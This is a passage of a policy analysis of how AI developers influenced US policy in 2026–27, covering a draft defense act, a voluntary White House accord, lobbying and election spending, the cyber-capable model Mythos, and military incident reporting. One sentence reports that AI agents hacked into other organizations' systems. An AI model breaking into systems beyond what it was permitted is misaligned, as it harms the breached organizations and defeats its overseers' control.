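| Draft 2027 defense act | Anthropic: limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons; OpenAI: a law on the riskiest uses | Human judgment rules, in the Senate committee's draft only | Google, OpenAI and xAI; Anthropic barred | Only through a public dispute over one | Weak |
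| White House accord, September 2026 | Meta: its own draft; Anthropic: slower development | Voluntary controls and audits | Google, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia; not Anthropic or Meta | No | Strong |

The table covers public decisions and mostly public requests, so it would miss advice that a company gave at a classified meeting. But if contracts win developers a hearing on safety, there should be some evidence of it in five major decisions over two years. The defense bill comes closest to a success, but in that case it was the collapse of the contract that helped.

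### Money, public alarm and officials' own views

Developers also try to influence policy by spending on lobbying and elections. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to disclosures, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. The final reports for 2026 are due in January 2027. Election spending has been much larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the September accord for his company. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

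The first fund had raised about six times what Anthropic gave. Trump has mostly done what its donors wanted, but he already opposed heavy regulation before they gave, so the effect of their money is very hard to isolate. Spending does not explain who got a hearing on Mythos either, because Anthropic was funding the other side of the argument when Wiles agreed to see Amodei.

Public alarm explains the accord better than it explains the earlier decisions. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other organizations' systems. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pact on controls, audits and board oversight. The incidents gave the companies and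 the White House a reason to announce something, while the pact's voluntary form fits its drafters' preferences.

Officials' own views probably predict the Trump-era decisions better than any other single factor. The plan, the order and the accord all left frontier developers free to decline. The order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself because companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei and Zuckerberg presented it as a first step. Officials already favored the voluntary testing that some developers requested. Anthropic's request for tighter chip export controls, which the administration did not want, failed even though the company held a Pentagon agreement when the plan came out.

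The exception is officials' attention to cyber risk, which began in the spring of 2026. The administration issued no order on testing frontier models in its first 16 months. Then a company it was trying to exclude showed it Mythos, a model that could break into widely used software, and the administration issued an order within eight weeks. Rival developers were close to matching Mythos, so officials would probably have faced the same problem by the end of the year. Mythos seems to have led the administration to act sooner and to focus the order on cybersecurity.

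### Safety requests that also serve sales

Several of the measures that passed easily would protect people and also create customers for AI developers. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A small hospital with no security staff would benefit from a model that finds flaws in its systems, and it might also become a paying customer of the model's supplier. Trump's June memorandum on national security directed agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, which serves sales more directly.

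Congress is considering similar help. The House bill would set up a framework to speed the approval and deployment of AI models on Pentagon platforms (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee's version orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Field found the House especially friendly to industry in its rules on buying commercial products (*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

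A rough way to separate the two kinds of request is to ask whether a company would still want the measure if it could never sell to anyone the measure helps. Government testing for bioweapons risk passes this test, since it takes the developer time and may delay a release, but faster approval of Pentagon software does not. Hospitals' access to cyber tools falls in between, and a company may sincerely want it for both safety and commercial reasons.

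Washington has also acted more firmly on developers' sales requests than on their safety requests. The order gives agencies 30 days to begin expanding cyber defense programs and access to tools, but it does not require developers to submit any model. An order can direct agencies far more easily than it can bind private firms, and better cyber defense does improve safety, so this difference does not mean that officials put the companies' profits ahead of safety.

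Incident reporting is the measure to watch because it would be awkward for suppliers and has support in both chambers. The House bill would require the Pentagon to identify, track and analyze AI failures in development, testing, purchasing and use. The Senate committee's repository would cover failures, unintended behavior and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI. If a version becomes law, congressional staff with security clearances could look up whether, for example, a model had invented the sender of an intercepted message or lost track of a vehicle near a bridge, without relying on the developer or the officer who chose the model.
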